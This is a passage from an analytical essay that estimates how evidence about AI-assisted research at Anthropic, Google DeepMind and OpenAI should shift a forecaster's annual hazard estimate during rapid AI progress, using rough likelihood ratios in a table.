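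In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argues that coding may not be the bottleneck in AI research, which also requires people to decide which experiments to run, spot important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. Even so, Ord takes temporary accelerations seriously, including five years' progress in one year. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, that would raise a 5% annual hazard to 25% for that year.

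By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Taken at face value, this evidence gives no reason to change the estimated hazard.

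In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His remark suggests a higher hazard but doesn't include a number for the speed-up. Progress may have changed between October and November, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the October report. The company also competes for customers and investors, which gives it reasons to make such a remark whether or not progress is speeding up.

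The reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are compatible. If AI's share of the work rose steadily from 1% to 26% over six months, the calculation above gives only about one extra month of progress in that time. An index that moves mainly when a new model comes out could easily fail to show that. Cotra and Denain measured faster progress at OpenAI since February, but AI-led research probably didn't start it unless OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic in using AI this way. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research when OpenAI's faster progress began.

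To see how each piece of evidence might change the hazard, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI-led research has begun a new regime. The hazard for the next few years is 20% a year if it has and 5% if it hasn't. The likelihood ratios are rough guesses, and the last row treats the three pieces of evidence as independent.

| Evidence | How many times as likely under a new regime | Chance of a new regime | Predictive hazard |
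|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | | 50% | 12.5% |
| Anthropic's 26% | 3 | 75% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind's October report | 0.5 | 33% | 10% |
| Kavukcuoglu's remark | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| All three | 2.25 | 69% | 15% |

These changes are small compared with the effect of the starting probability. Someone who initially gave a new regime a 10% chance would end at 20%, with a predictive hazard of 8%.

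A year of results on a consistent index would be much stronger evidence. If Google DeepMind's index rose twice as fast as before without a matching rise in compute, that result might be ten times as likely under a new regime as without one, and the hazard would rise from 15% to 19%. If the index instead kept to its old trend while AI's share of the research kept growing, that result might be five times as likely without a new regime, and the hazard would fall to about 10%.
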